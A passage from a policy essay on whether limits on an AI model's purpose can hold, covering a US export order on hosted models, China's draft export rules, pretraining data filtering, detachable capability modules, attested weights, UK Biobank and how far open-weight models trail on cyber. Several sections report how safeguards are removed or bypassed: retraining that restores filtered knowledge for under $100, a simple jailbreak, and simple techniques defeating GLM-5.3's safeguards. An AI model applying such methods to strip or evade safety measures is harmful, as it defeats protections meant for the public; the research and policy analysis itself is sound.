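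Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?*, note that the United States had never before applied export controls to an AI model rather than to chips. The letter was secret until Bloomberg published it on 16 June. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examined the two provisions that Lutnick cited:

- Section 744.22 of the regulations, which concerns military intelligence in a defined set of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela
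- a provision of the 2018 statute that allows "interim controls" on emerging technology essential to national security.

The first does not fit the letter well, because Lutnick barred a Canadian schoolteacher as well as a Russian spy and did not explain which military intelligence uses the models made possible. Just Security called the breadth of the order unprecedented, since such letters normally restrict sales to specific customers.

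Anthropic disabled both models for everyone by midnight. The R Street Institute explains that people signed up with an email address and a form that did not ask for their nationality. Anthropic could see roughly where users were connecting from, but users can disguise their location, and a connection from San Francisco does not show whether the user is a citizen. Anthropic could perhaps have checked the passports of a few large customers' staff over several weeks, but not those of all its users in one evening.

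The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign staff. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that it locked most engineers at American laboratories out of their own best models, citing estimates that up to 70% of technical staff at leading laboratories are foreign-born. They probably overstate the effect, since many foreign-born engineers are citizens or permanent residents, whom the order did not cover. But excluding even a small share of staff would have made ordinary work on the models difficult.

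Two weeks later, on 26 June, the department eased the order for Mythos 5. Reddie quotes Lutnick's letter, which lifted the licence requirement for a list of "certain trusted partners", including major American companies and government agencies. Lutnick also exempted those partners' foreign employees and Anthropic's own. The government then reversed the order on Fable too. Poireault reported that the models returned on 1 July, 19 days after the first letter, with the new classifier on Fable.

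The company Legion Legaltech sued the government in a federal court in Washington on 23 June. It argued that the law does not treat access to a hosted model as an export, and that Fable's answers are "informational materials", which Congress has protected from some economic controls. Because access came back eight days later, the court may have little left to decide, and the Commerce Department could again treat access to a hosted model as an export.

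### Is using a hosted model an export?

When someone in Paris sends Fable a question, the weights stay on the provider's servers and only an answer crosses the border. Lutnick's letter treated this as an export. It covered both sending or taking the model out of the country and releasing it to a foreign national, which would be a deemed export if the person was in the United States.

Harvard Law Review doubts that either happens. Under the regulations, a release has to reveal the technology. BIS explained in 2016 that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that potential access to technology is not a release. BIS has also treated cloud computing as a service outside its regulations. Someone who rents a powerful computer over the internet does not receive the computer. Similarly, someone who asks Fable a question never sees its weights, architecture or source code.

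The government's best reply is distillation, because a model trained on Fable's answers gains part of its ability. Anthropic itself has accused DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories of doing this. Harvard Law Review compares distillation to reverse engineering ordinary software. Programmers can recover something like a program's source code from its object code, the form a computer runs, but the regulations leave object code out of deemed exports. If the possibility of slow and costly reconstruction does not make giving someone a program a release, it is hard to see why it should make a conversation with a model one.

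That comparison is strong for an ordinary user and weaker for a laboratory that runs thousands of fake accounts to copy the model. But BIS could have issued a letter targeting such laboratories, whereas Lutnick's order covered everyone.

Rozenshtein has suggested a narrower theory, in which an individual answer is itself controlled technology if it contains information needed to make a controlled item. A model that explained how to build a listed missile part would then release technology to whoever had asked. This theory avoids the problem because the user does receive the answer. It would also fit a purpose limit better, since it depends on what the model provides. But Lutnick's letter named the two models and no particular answers.

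Harvard Law Review also considers whether the government could have used sanctions law instead. The Treasury already bars Americans from supplying certain cloud-based services to Russia. But the statute behind those sanctions exempts informational materials, and it would be a stretch to interpret the word "release" in the Commerce Department's law the way the Treasury interprets its own law.

The essay also argues that the published exclusion gave Anthropic a plausible defence. That seems doubtful, because the exclusion requires that people be able to download the model or pass it on. Many people could use Fable, but none of them could do either.

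If courts accepted the government's theory, a provider that hosts a model, vets its customers and reads its logs would need a licence before a foreign user could ask the model a question, while a developer that posted the weights online would need none. That would give developers a reason to publish the weights even when structured access would be safer.

### Sorting people by nationality

Lutnick's order restricted access by nationality, regardless of purpose. It barred a foreign specialist who used Mythos to protect a hospital, but not an American who wanted to attack the same hospital. The R Street Institute points out that the order also did not stop Americans from passing the model's answers to foreigners.

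The cited provision on military intelligence depends on purpose, but the order dropped that condition. The June easing partly reversed this. Lutnick's list named organisations the government trusted, much as Anthropic's own programmes do, and foreign staff at those organisations could use Mythos again. But a foreign hospital that was not on the list still could not show what it wanted the model for unless it or Anthropic applied for a licence.

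The order did little about the jailbreak. According to the R Street Institute, Anthropic described the method as little more than asking the model to read a codebase and fix its flaws, and it also worked on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which stayed available. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that the government later restricted GPT-5.6 too.

On 13 June the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, the open-weight model that Hugging Face later used to investigate the attack on its systems. Z.ai advertised access without borders. Graylin and Rosenwasser see the release as a response to the order. Z.ai must have trained the model well before 12 June, so the order can only have affected the timing and the marketing. But the release gave foreign users who had just lost access to Fable a model they could download and that a US order could not disable.

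### Where controls can still work

Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control once weights are public, and that export controls can then work only at the right chokepoints. The structure of the American rules suggests several possible chokepoints, none of which is the published file.

One point at which export controls could apply is a model's first publication. BIS could amend the exclusion for published models so that a developer needed a licence to post the most dangerous weights, as it once did for encryption. An American developer would probably obey, because it can be found and has a good deal to lose. The rule would face the First Amendment objections that ended the encryption case, and it would not bind Chinese developers such as Z.ai. An essay in Just Security argues against such controls because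 developers would have to check the identity of everyone who wanted a model, which would end open access and do little about misuse inside the United States.

Governments can also control hardware at the border, because chips are physical objects with serial numbers. Webster (2026) notes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the most capable open models can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware to run at full capacity. In May 2025 BIS warned that selling access to advanced chips could require a licence if the seller knew that the customer would use them to train models for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Such a requirement limits use by purpose, regardless of who holds the weights. Hardware controls are much less useful for a model like Muse Spark Open, which needs only two desktop computers.

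The regulations also limit what Americans may do for certain foreign users, even with items the regulations don't otherwise cover. An American engineer could need a licence to help a Chinese military intelligence unit adapt a published model, although the unit needed none to download it. A limit on purpose survives publication most clearly in this part of American export law. The restriction binds Americans wherever they are, but not the unit's own engineers, who may not need American help.

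### China's draft rules

On 16 October 2026 China's Ministry of Commerce and Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports (Announcement No. 48 of 2026). The public could comment until 15 November. Twenty-three of the technologies concern AI, including large models, agents and computing clusters. The controls would not cover technology that has already entered the public domain through open-source release or academic papers.

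The ministry's spokesperson explained the plan in answers that CCTV News (2026) published as *Commerce Ministry Spokesperson Answers Questions on Revising the Export Catalogue*. The test for an AI model is whether restricted technology moves from inside China to somewhere outside it. The ministry applied that test to the common ways of offering a model abroad:

- **Access through an API, a website or an app:** not a technology export, even if the model is restricted
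- **Installing a restricted model on a customer's computers abroad:** an export that needs a licence
- **Running it on the developer's own cloud abroad:** an export, but the developer can get an automatic licence
- **Releasing it as open source:** also eligible for an automatic licence, which the ministry expects to issue almost as soon as the developer files.

A foreign user can send questions to a restricted, hosted Chinese model without anyone needing a licence, which is the opposite of Lutnick's theory.

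The draft is stricter than American law on open release, though the ministry presents it as support for open source. A Chinese developer whose model was on the restricted list would have to file before publishing it, while an American developer can publish without telling BIS. In 2000, the American government similarly required people to send an email before posting encryption code. Caixin's *China Restricts or Bans Exports of 40 Technologies in AI, Biomedicine and Solar* (2026) reports that models above two trillion parameters would be restricted, which would exempt most open-weight models.

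Some of the categories are defined by purpose. A state media commentary, Yuyuan Tantian's *What Is the "China AI Ban" About?* (2026), explains that the draft would restrict exports of agents above a certain level of performance, but prohibit exports of those built mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work. The draft would also prohibit exports of models of any size trained on what China classes as core data. The ministry also plans to prohibit exports of technology for generating malicious code with AI, and to restrict exports of technology for AI-assisted vulnerability searches. Because the automatic licence covers only restricted technologies, a developer presumably could not publish a prohibited one.

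The draft considers a model's purpose only before release. Once a developer publishes a restricted model under an automatic licence, the model is in the public domain, and the ministries would no longer control what a foreign army did with it. Unlike an agent, whose designer can say what it was built for, a general-purpose model has no main use that an official could check.

Since 16 October, the temporary rules have required exporters to register before they transfer a listed technology abroad or license it for use there, and to state who will receive it and what it is for. These questions suit a sale to one customer, but a developer who uploads weights for anyone to download cannot answer them usefully. According to Yuyuan Tantian, DeepSeek and MiniMax had both registered within a week and gone ahead with open releases.

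Registration gives Beijing advance notice of a release. Webster argued in August that the government could stop Chinese companies from publishing weights, by legal or other means, and that it evidently had not considered the risks of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 too great. He thought a growing threat of cyberattacks on China could change that. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that officials discussed restricting foreign access to the most advanced models with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai in July. If the ministries later stopped granting the licences automatically, they could hold back a new model without a new law, but they could not recall versions that people abroad had already downloaded.

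## Can a limit on purpose be built into the weights?

Licences, data protection law and export controls restrict what people do. A developer could instead try to change the model itself, so that a published copy would be of little use for the wrong purpose, whoever held it. Hedlin's case against banning open-weight models relies partly on the expectation that American researchers will find ways to remove dangerous capabilities and build guardrails that users cannot easily strip out.

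A limit on purpose is hard to build into the weights because the same capability can serve different purposes, depending on the user. The hospital's depression model does the same calculation for a psychiatrist as for an insurer, so the hospital could not remove anything from it that would stop the insurer and still leave the psychiatrist with a working tool. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in biology, where a capability that helps one person cure a disease can help another make one, and a developer who removes it takes it away from both.

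The developer could leave the capability in and train the model to refuse suspicious requests, but a downloaded model cannot check who is asking or why. Further training can also remove safeguards that a developer adds after the main training, and Casper and colleagues conclude that developers can only hope to make removal burdensome.

### Leaving the knowledge out

Limits last longer when the model never learned the dangerous material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models from scratch on text from which they had removed documents about dual-use biology. Each model had 6.9 billion weights and learned from 550 billion tokens (words and word fragments). The researchers used a list of key terms to flag suspicious documents. In the strictest version, they removed every flagged document, about 8% of the main training text. In a milder version, a classifier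 reviewed some of the flagged documents and restored those it judged harmless. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to biological weapons but harmless in itself. They did not test whether the models could help make a weapon. The questions were easy to guess, since always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46%. The researchers therefore left out questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and added a harder test in which the model had to judge each answer separately. The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder test. The researchers saw no loss in general knowledge, reading comprehension or common sense.

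When trained on the missing subject, as an attacker would train them, the filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, more than ten times as much as models with the best existing safeguards added after training. Further training on unrelated text did not restore the knowledge either, so a company that adapts such a model to its own documents is unlikely to undo the filter by accident.

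The filter did not help when the missing information was in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when they could read the abstract. Adding a different kind of safeguard reduced the models' ability to do this, but no defence in the study withstood a combination of attacks. This weakness matters less if the attacker has to find the right passage first, because they could then read it without the model. It matters more if the model can search the web by itself.

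O'Brien and colleagues see an advantage for hosted models. A provider could serve everyone the same weights but keep dual-use knowledge in a separate database that only trusted users can access.

Filtering also seems to suit some limits better than others. It works on precise knowledge that comes from a small part of the training text, but it has worked poorly on behaviour such as toxic language. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because such behaviour doesn't require precise knowledge. Filtering therefore has no equivalent to a clause like BLOOM's ban on harassment. Casper and colleagues report that filtering was ineffective in one test on OpenAI's gpt-oss, and that whether it can separate closely linked skills, such as attacking and defending computer systems, is still unclear.

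### What it costs to put the knowledge back

O'Brien and colleagues admit that 10,000 steps "is not a very large amount". Anyone who can run a hundred steps can probably run several thousand. The researchers expected getting good training material to be the main obstacle, since WMDP's makers had spent more than $200,000 on its datasets and tests.

Studies published in 2026 support parts of this result and weaken others. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models of up to 1.8 billion weights. Removing single tokens from the training data, instead of whole documents, did less damage to neighbouring subjects such as biology. The largest token-filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power,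 compared with about one thirtieth when whole documents were removed. It also needed 13 times as much retraining to recover its medical knowledge as a model whose medical knowledge the researchers had tried to erase after training. But larger models needed less retraining in proportion to their original training, so the protection may be weaker in models hundreds of times this size.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained on filtered text but also regularly took a step that made the model worse at predicting medical documents. Their largest model, with about a billion weights, then needed 2.09 million tokens of medical text to match an unfiltered model, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone. That is about twenty times as much, but still only about one ten-thousandth of the text in the model's original training.

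The least encouraging evidence comes from biology. Protein language models learn from protein sequences much as other language models learn from text, and biologists use them to predict the effects of mutations. Developers usually publish the weights, and their preferred safeguard is filtering the training data. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) describes models trained without viral proteins. These models performed worse on viral proteins, especially the larger models, but almost as well on other proteins. Restoring the lost performance in the largest model, which has three billion weights, cost at most about $80 in computing. The paper calls filtering "moderately effective" at lowering performance but not durable.

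They also estimate that someone with a suitable dataset could reverse the safeguard in *Deep Ignorance* for less than $100. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* that the resistance measured in those models may be largely an artefact, though their runs were short and they repeated each only three times.

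The studies measure recovery differently, so their token counts are not comparable. Together they suggest that filtering is the best safeguard available for published weights, and that it works more because suitable data and skill are scarce than because computing is expensive. It would probably stop a careless or inexperienced person, but it would do much less against an organised group.

This barrier does not depend on purpose either. A vaccine laboratory that downloads a filtered model faces the same obstacle as an attacker in getting the missing knowledge. If anything, the laboratory is better placed, because it already has data and expertise. The filter may therefore let through more legitimate researchers than malicious amateurs, but only because the researchers have these resources, which a hostile state laboratory also has.

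### Capabilities that a developer can detach

Filtering produces one model for everybody. A provider that wanted to offer versions with and without virology would have to train each one separately, which is too expensive for the largest models. Several groups have tried to produce the different versions from a single training run.

*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes an early form of the idea, in which the developer sets aside some of the model's weights for hazardous material. During training, text on that subject changes only the reserved weights. The developer switches those weights off for all other text, so the rest of the model learns to work without them. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero, which should remove most of the hazardous knowledge.

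Roland and colleagues extended this to several subjects at once. Their method, called GRAM, adds small modules to each layer of the model, one for each sensitive subject:

1. When the training text is about virology, the main part of the model and the virology module both run. The text always changes the module, but changes the main part only some of the time.
2. When the text is general, it changes the main part. Now and then a randomly chosen module runs too, so that the main part learns to work with or without it.
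3. After training, the developer keeps or deletes each module.

The researchers trained models with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, an uncommon programming language that stood in for a company's private code. The four modules allow 16 combinations. GRAM's results came close to those of separately filtered models, and in a comparison of five versions it needed a fifth of the computing power. It also removed subjects more thoroughly when labelling was poor. With half the training text unlabelled, GRAM models performed as well on the removed subjects as an ordinary model 60% of the way through its training, compared with 85% for filtered models. Removal was therefore far from total, although in small models some of the remaining ability is probably general command of language.

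GRAM withstood hostile training about as well as filtering did, but the test used only about half a million tokens. Roland and colleagues expect that training on more tokens would bring back part of the knowledge.

The method is still at the research stage. Roland and colleagues tested models of up to five billion weights, and ran the largest sizes only once. They do not know whether it works at the scale of leading models, or whether the later training that turns a model into an assistant would blur the separation. They also acknowledge that it may be impossible to separate skills that overlap heavily. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) reports a related approach for mixture-of-experts models, which send each piece of text to a few of many specialised blocks. The approach moves a model's existing hazardous knowledge into blocks that the developer can remove. The parts that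 all text passes through stay fixed during the move, so any hazardous knowledge stored there may remain.

Someone still has to decide who gets the full version. Suppose a company trains a general speech model with a module for detecting depression. It could openly release the model without the module, and nobody would have to prove their purpose to use it. It could also host the full version for psychiatrists. This would be safer than filtering requests to a single model, as providers of tiered access do now, because the version other customers use would lack the capability. But the company would have to check that the psychiatrists were psychiatrists. If it sent them the full weights instead, one of them could leak the file, as someone did with LLaMA, and an insurer could get it.

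The module also restricts use less precisely than a purpose limit would. It can separate virology from the rest of biology, but a virologist who receives it can use it for anything virology makes possible.

### Weights that run only on approved hardware

A provider can also send customers encrypted weights and control the key, a technique called confidential computing. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, explains that some processors contain a "hardware enclave", a protected area with keys built into the chip. The processor encrypts any data that leaves it, and other programs on the same machine cannot read what is inside the enclave. The enclave can also prove to someone elsewhere that it is genuine and running the expected software, which is called attestation.

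NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* describes how this works when the machine belongs to a customer. The model provider prepares and signs the software, encrypts the weights and sets the conditions for releasing the key. The customer starts the software on its own machine. A checking service sends a new random number, and the machine returns evidence about its chips and software that includes the number, so nobody can reuse old evidence. If the evidence meets the provider's conditions and the customer's identity is correct, the key goes to the protected memory and the model starts. The service refuses to release the key if, for example, someone has changed the software or switched off a security feature. NVIDIA calls this "the point where the business agreement becomes enforceable".

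Releasing a model's key only after attestation comes closer to a purpose limit than anything else a provider can do with a copy that has left its servers. A hospital could give the key for its depression model to clinics and refuse insurers. It could also ship the model inside a program that keeps a log, or that writes results only to a patient's record, and a clinic that altered the program would get no key. A watermark or fingerprint can at most help to trace a copy afterwards. But attestation proves only which program is running and on which machine, not the purpose it is used for. A clinic with a valid key could still run the model on job applicants and read the result from the screen.

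The technology is already on sale for data centres. NVIDIA says its Blackwell chips and confidential computing let organisations run Google's Gemini models in their own data centres, which suits hospitals, banks and public bodies that are not allowed to send data elsewhere. Google Cloud says such organisations previously had to rely on open-source models and tools. *The Open-Weight Paradox* argues that protecting weights in this way does not require specially designed chips.

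This technology is much less developed for personal devices. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026) proposes licences that tie a model's weights to a single device, so the owner cannot move them to another, and describes the idea as new, as far as its authors know.

Customers who run encrypted weights keep their data in-house, but they do not get the independence that supporters of open release want. They cannot examine the weights, retrain them freely or give them to a colleague, and they need a key on the provider's terms. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* finds that locally installed products from the large technology companies often "reconfigure, rather than eliminate" dependence on them. If a provider stopped issuing keys, perhaps on a government's orders, its customers could be unable to use the weights.

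The protection also has to hold against the person who owns the machine. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that today's confidential computing was not built to withstand sustained attacks by highly capable adversaries, such as states. It calls for a "secure weight module", a tamper-resistant device that would store the weights, do all the calculations inside and expose only a few simple functions. Nobody has built one yet. Until someone does, an attacker who extracted the weights once could post them as an ordinary file, for example as a torrent.

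## How well, and for how long, does restricted access hold?

Advocates of structured access propose letting people use a model or dataset without giving them a copy that could spread beyond the provider's control. This preserves a purpose limit only if the gatekeeper recognises prohibited purposes, the files do not leak, and nobody else publishes something equivalent.

### UK Biobank's gatekeeping

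UK Biobank is a British charity that holds genetic, health and lifestyle data on half a million volunteers. According to BMJ Group's *Protecting health data at UK Biobank*, more than 22,000 researchers in 60 countries have used the data. Applicants must work for a credible research organisation, and their project must be health-related and in the public interest. UK Biobank runs background checks and refers doubtful applications to an expert committee.

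Das reported in November 2023, in *Health data donated for medical research shared with insurance firms*, that UK Biobank had opened its database to firms in the insurance sector several times between 2020 and 2023, despite a pledge not to. The firms were consultancies and technology companies that wanted to build tools to help insurers predict a person's risk of chronic disease. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier cite this report, and the case it describes comes close to their depression scenario.

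Digital Health's *UK Biobank denies sharing health data without volunteers’ knowledge* reported the charity's reply that volunteers had known how researchers would use their data. The government agreed, and Viscount Camrose explained in an answer to Parliament that the pledge covered identifiable data (Parallel Parliament, *Medical Records*, 2023). The consent form had told volunteers that industry researchers could receive de-identified data, which lacks names and other direct identifiers.

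By this account, UK Biobank knew who the firms were and counted their work as health research, so nobody was tricked. Yves Moreau, a genetics and AI expert, still called the sharing a "serious and disturbing breach of trust", according to BioNews' *UK Biobank responds to claim it shared data with insurance companies*. A purpose as broad as health research in the public interest gives the gatekeeper a lot of discretion over which uses qualify, and the volunteers may disagree with its decisions. UK Biobank now writes that it "used to" treat applicants from insurance companies like other researchers.

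In April 2026 sellers offered de-identified records of the charity's volunteers on Xianyu, a second-hand marketplace owned by Alibaba. Inoue and Viberg Johansson (2026), in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, describe this as data moving out of approved research into commercial settings. They conclude that checking people before granting access is not enough, and that an institution should remain accountable for what its researchers do with the data afterwards.

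De-identification offers the volunteers only partial protection. The Guardian matched one volunteer to her record using health details she gave the newspaper. UK Biobank replied that this was not a failure of confidentiality, because an outsider would need matching information from another source. That reply is fair for a stranger on a marketplace, but insurers often have that kind of information about their customers.

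UK Biobank closed the dataset and is now reopening it in stages. According to Caixin, it will review the identity, qualifications and data management of researchers and their institutions, look for violations more actively, and punish them. It has also moved towards structured access. The University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026) advertises a meeting on 16 December where UK Biobank's scientific training officer will speak and attendees can ask about the new analysis platform and what researchers may export from it.

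### Copies that get out

Approved recipients have leaked models too. In January 2024, a language model called Miqu appeared on Hugging Face. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that it was a compressed copy of an older Mistral model and that an employee of an early-access customer had leaked it. Mistral had watermarked the copy, which may have helped trace the leak but did not reverse it.

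Meta and Mistral both lost control of model weights after giving copies to outsiders. A provider that hosts its model instead of sharing copies avoids that risk, though it still has to keep out thieves and trust its own staff. The public record is a poor guide to how often thieves succeed, because a company that loses its weights has little reason to announce it, and someone who wants to use a stolen model quietly has no reason to post it.

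A rival can also copy much of a model's ability without its weights, by training another model on its outputs, which is called distillation. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of distilling Anthropic's models. If the accusation is right, Moonshot copied some of those models' abilities even though the weights never left Anthropic's servers.

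### AlphaFold 3 and its reproductions

Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 3 predicts the shapes of proteins together with other molecules, including drugs. When DeepMind announced it in May 2024, people could use it only through a web server, and could not test proteins against potential drugs there. According to Human Progress' *AI protein prediction tool AlphaFold3 is now more open*, DeepMind wanted to balance research access against its commercial interests, since its spin-off Isomorphic Labs was using the model to discover drugs. Scientists objected that they could not reproduce the results, and in November 2024 DeepMind published the code for non-commercial use.

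Google provides the AlphaFold 3 weights only on request. They are free for non-commercial use, but Google grants access at its sole discretion, normally answering in two or three business days. People may use the weights only if they received them directly from Google, so a scientist who gets them from a colleague has no permission to use them. The terms also forbid training a similar model on AlphaFold 3's predictions.

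Other groups built their own versions of AlphaFold 3 from DeepMind's published description. BiopharmaTrend's *AlphaFold3 Goes Open Source* lists two that existed by the time the code came out. Chai Discovery offered Chai-1 through a web server with similar restrictions, and Ligo Biosciences had released an unrestricted model that could do only part of what AlphaFold 3 does. In the same month as the code release, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology released Boltz-1 under the permissive MIT licence, so a drug company could download a model of the same kind about six months after DeepMind's announcement.

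OpenFold3 followed on 28 October 2025, when OpenFold published it as a research preview under Apache 2.0. Science News' *The AI model OpenFold3 takes a crucial step in making protein predictions* describes how a consortium led by Mohammed AlQuraishi at Columbia University painstakingly reconstructed AlphaFold 3 to build OpenFold3.

Scientists can now choose between seven such models in one package, Hugging Face's *AlphaFold3-family model weights, converted to run in one package*. Five have Apache 2.0 licences, including OpenFold3, Chai-1 and a model from ByteDance. Boltz-2 has the MIT licence, and RoseTTAFold3, from the University of Washington, has the similarly permissive BSD licence. In a quick check on one small protein, the seven models' predictions were off by 0.52 to 1.75 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre), compared with 0.61 for AlphaFold 3. The check shows that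 the models work, but one easy protein is little evidence of how well they predict drug binding.

The package leaves out AlphaFold 3's own weights because Google requires people to request them. Google has therefore kept control of the weights quite well, at least in this case. It has not achieved the wider aim of keeping companies from using this kind of model, because it could not forbid others to solve the same problem and the protein structures needed for training are largely public.

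### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

Developers of open-weight large language models are working towards the same abilities as restricted models and release their own some months later, so nobody needs to set out to reproduce a particular restricted model.

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, estimated the delay for cybersecurity. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks in skills such as finding flaws and cryptography, ranging from beginner level to tasks for people with more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. The second was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model tried it ten times.

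AISI then found the closed model with the most similar results and compared release dates. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well on the short tasks as the best closed models from February and got as far on the network as a closed model from November 2025. This gave a lag of four to seven months, down from the six to ten months AISI had measured for open models released between January and September 2025. The range describes the best open model and not open models in general, because DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse on the network than a closed model that was released seven months earlier and was not among the strongest even then.

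AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it comes from fewer tests and does not show why a model got stuck. The simulated network also had no defenders. However, AISI did not tune the open models to maximize their performance, as a determined attacker might.

Other estimates use different tests. *Open-weight models* lists estimates over time from the research group Epoch AI, mostly based on an index that combines many benchmarks. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a cybersecurity version of that index. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compared GLM-5.2 with earlier closed models on its own evaluations. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports a figure from Lyptus Research, which used 291 tasks. A forum analysis, *How far behind are open models?*, used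 17 benchmarks, some public and some private.

| Source | What it measured | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Overall capability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Overall capability | 4 months |
| CAISI, on GLM-5.2 | Overall capability | About 6 months |
| CAISI, on GLM-5.2 | Cybersecurity | About 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| Lyptus Research, in The Decoder | Offensive cybersecurity | 5.7 months |
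| Barry, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |

Developers can prepare for tests they have seen, so the difference between public and private benchmarks is a reason to suspect that the shorter estimates of the gap are too short. All the estimates are averages or snapshots, and a sudden jump by the closed models can temporarily widen the gap.

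That happened in April 2026, when Anthropic gave selected organisations Claude Mythos Preview, an early version of the Mythos models. AISI warned that its July estimate did not predict whether open models would match this jump. At first they did not. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Moonshot's new model, Kimi K3, failed to take full control of the target in any of 41 tasks, while the strongest closed models did so in 20 on average. Kimi K3 completed the simulated network attack in only one of ten attempts.

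Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 on 14 August. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the company held back the weights for two weeks while vetted partners tested the model, then published them under the MIT licence. Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people used or changed the model after release, Axios reported in *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) concluded in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits by itself, as Anthropic's Mythos Preview could. Simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests. Anthropic sells a competing product, but here it was admitting that its own lead had lasted less than five months.

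### What defenders did with the head start

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview so that defenders could repair their software before attackers had a similar model. It started the scheme, called Project Glasswing, on 7 April with about 50 partners. On 22 May, Anthropic reported in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that it and its partners had found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities.

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, got the clearest benefit. It had fixed 22 security bugs in Firefox 148 with help from an earlier public model. Mozilla says an early version of Mythos Preview found 271 vulnerabilities that were fixed in Firefox 150, in a statement quoted by the security specialist Bruce Schneier in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026). Mozilla has paid engineers, controls its own code and can send updates to its users.

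Volunteers who maintain free software have fewer of these advantages. By 22 May Anthropic had reported 530 serious bugs to open-source projects, which had patched 75 of them. Some of the delay was normal, because maintainers usually have 90 days before anyone publishes a flaw. Anthropic may also have missed some patches. But several maintainers told the company that they were overloaded, and some asked it to report bugs more slowly.

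Fixes remained slow. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) counted 26,153 findings nearly five months into the project, of which Anthropic's public ledger marked 202 as fixed. Anthropic's dashboard listed 421, and Garrity, who works for a security vendor, could not reconcile the two figures. Schneier had already complained in June that Anthropic was withholding details and asking people to trust it. Even on the higher count, projects had fixed under 2% of the findings by about the time GLM-5.3 came out. Many of the rest were probably minor or wrong, since among the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude called 91.5% serious and the maintainers only 51.3%.

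In October, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) showed in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* that GLM-5.3 could attack the current version of Firefox by using security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. It succeeded against all six releases from 17 September to 26 October, at a cost of about $1,000 each after the researchers had spent more than $100,000 on preparation. Similar attempts on Google's Chrome failed. Mozilla's earlier repairs still helped, because an attacker with GLM-5.3 could no longer use those 271 flaws against an updated browser. But the head start did not fully protect Firefox's users, and how quickly a company delivers its repairs now matters at least as much as how early it finds the flaws.

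Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that restricting Mythos was backwards because it kept the best model from defenders while attackers could run a strong open model in private. He is right that 50 partners are very few. His argument is a good one for admitting more defenders faster, as Anthropic has since done, but a weak one for publishing Mythos, which would have given attackers the better model too.

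It is too early to tell how much harm the delay prevented. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) discusses a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures in October that some people called "Black October". Disclosures also rise when defenders find more flaws, and Lambert thought the strain on emergency responders looked like a sign that the system was working.

A few months' delay helps when defenders can use the time to remove the danger, as Mozilla partly did. It helps much less in biology if Amodei is right that a defence against an engineered virus would take years. A delay changes nothing for an applicant rejected by a hidden model unless a legislature uses the time to pass a law or a regulator uses it to start inspections.

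### Data that nobody else can collect

People often argue that withholding a model or dataset is pointless because someone else will soon publish an equivalent. This is reasonable for general-purpose models, where the delay is now well under a year, and AlphaFold 3 suggests that it also applies to specialised models trained on public data.

UK Biobank can keep its purpose limit for decades if it vets researchers well and keeps them from taking copies away. A competitor would have to recruit another half a million people and follow their health for years, and even then it would have different people's data. UK Biobank also has more to lose from a single leak, because volunteers cannot change their genomes, whereas Mozilla can repair Firefox after an attack.

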